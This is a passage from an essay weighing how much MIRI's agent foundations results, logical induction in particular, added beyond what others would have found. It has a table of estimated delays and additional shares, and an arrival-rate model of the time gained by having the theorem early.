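At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. MIRI had been the main employer for this type of work.

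Some of the researchers carried on. Demski continued to study when an agent can trust its successors, and Sam Eisenstat developed a mathematical theory of concepts. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesian probability MIRI had once supported, already had her own program with other funding. But at least three of the five people who wrote *Logical Induction* were mainly doing something else by 2025. Nate Soares was warning the public about AI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had moved to reproductive genetics, and Critch had started a company.

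The money for those who continued came largely from donors worried about AI. No mathematics department or logic group took over the program, and no company hired the team to develop its theorems. This supports the estimate that logical induction had few independent drivers. But it is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2016, because by 2024 anyone interested in the theorem could read it for free, and the remaining work may have seemed unattractive for other reasons. Many mathematically skilled researchers had also moved to language models, which offered more jobs and faster results.

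Singular learning theory would probably change if its alignment funding disappeared, and the work on language models would be the most likely to stop. Watanabe's group and the Melbourne mathematicians were working before the funding arrived, and statisticians would keep using WAIC.

### When nobody uses the result

Logical induction has the highest additional share of any result here but almost no outside users. A sceptic can object that a high share means little when hardly anyone uses the result, and that a program could score well on additionality by choosing questions nobody else cares about. The table lists outside use beside each share.

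| Result | Delay | Additional share | Use outside alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 8 to 30 years | 57% to 85% | Very little |
| Cooperation between identical programs | None | 0% | Game theory since 1988, smart contracts |
| Cooperation by proof | 3 to 12 years | 29% to 68% | Little |
| Cooperation by proof with a length limit | 5 to 15 years | 43% to 73% | Little |
| Mathematics of singular learning theory | None | 0% | Widespread in Bayesian statistics |
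| Learning coefficients of trained networks | 1 to 4 years | 20% to 57% | Some machine-learning research |
| Tracking what language models learn | 2 to 8 years | 37% to 74% | Little so far |

The objection is right about present use. A natural reply is that people can find applications for theorems long after they are proved, as Google did when it used the Perron–Frobenius theorem to rank web pages. On this view, MIRI's theorems might suddenly become valuable.

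Under the arrival model, this reply is weaker than it looks. Nobody else was looking for logical induction because few people had a use for it. If a use appeared, more people would look and the arrival rate would rise. Suppose the rate is 0.05 a year until a valuable application appears after ten years, then jumps to 0.5. There is a 61% chance that nobody else finds the theorem in those ten years, in which case others would take another two years on average to find it. Having the theorem early therefore saves an expected 1.2 years of waiting, even if people go on using it for a century. If AI systems have cut the two-year wait to six months by then, the expected saving is about four months.

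If there is only a 10% chance that the application ever appears, the expected saving falls to about six weeks, or less than two weeks with the help of AI. For a theorem that large companies urgently needed, even that could be worth a lot of money. But it is a small fraction of what a reader might infer from the 57% to 85% in the table without the column on use.

The best counterargument is that people may not recognize a need until someone gives them the concept. If engineers had never heard of logical induction, they might build AI systems with a cruder way of handling uncertainty about mathematical claims and never look for a better one. The rate would then stay low after the application appeared, and the early theorem would save many more years. This is more plausible for a definition, such as a market that no efficient trader can exploit, than for a technical improvement like Critch's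 length limit. A defender could support the argument by naming a group that changed its plans after reading the paper.

Demski and others build on logical induction when they study how an agent should reason about itself, and an AI system that takes over this research might too. A defender could count this as a use of the theorem. But then the theorem, like the HOL reflection procedure, counts as progress towards the program's main goal, so it can't also count as a benefit that remains if the program fails.
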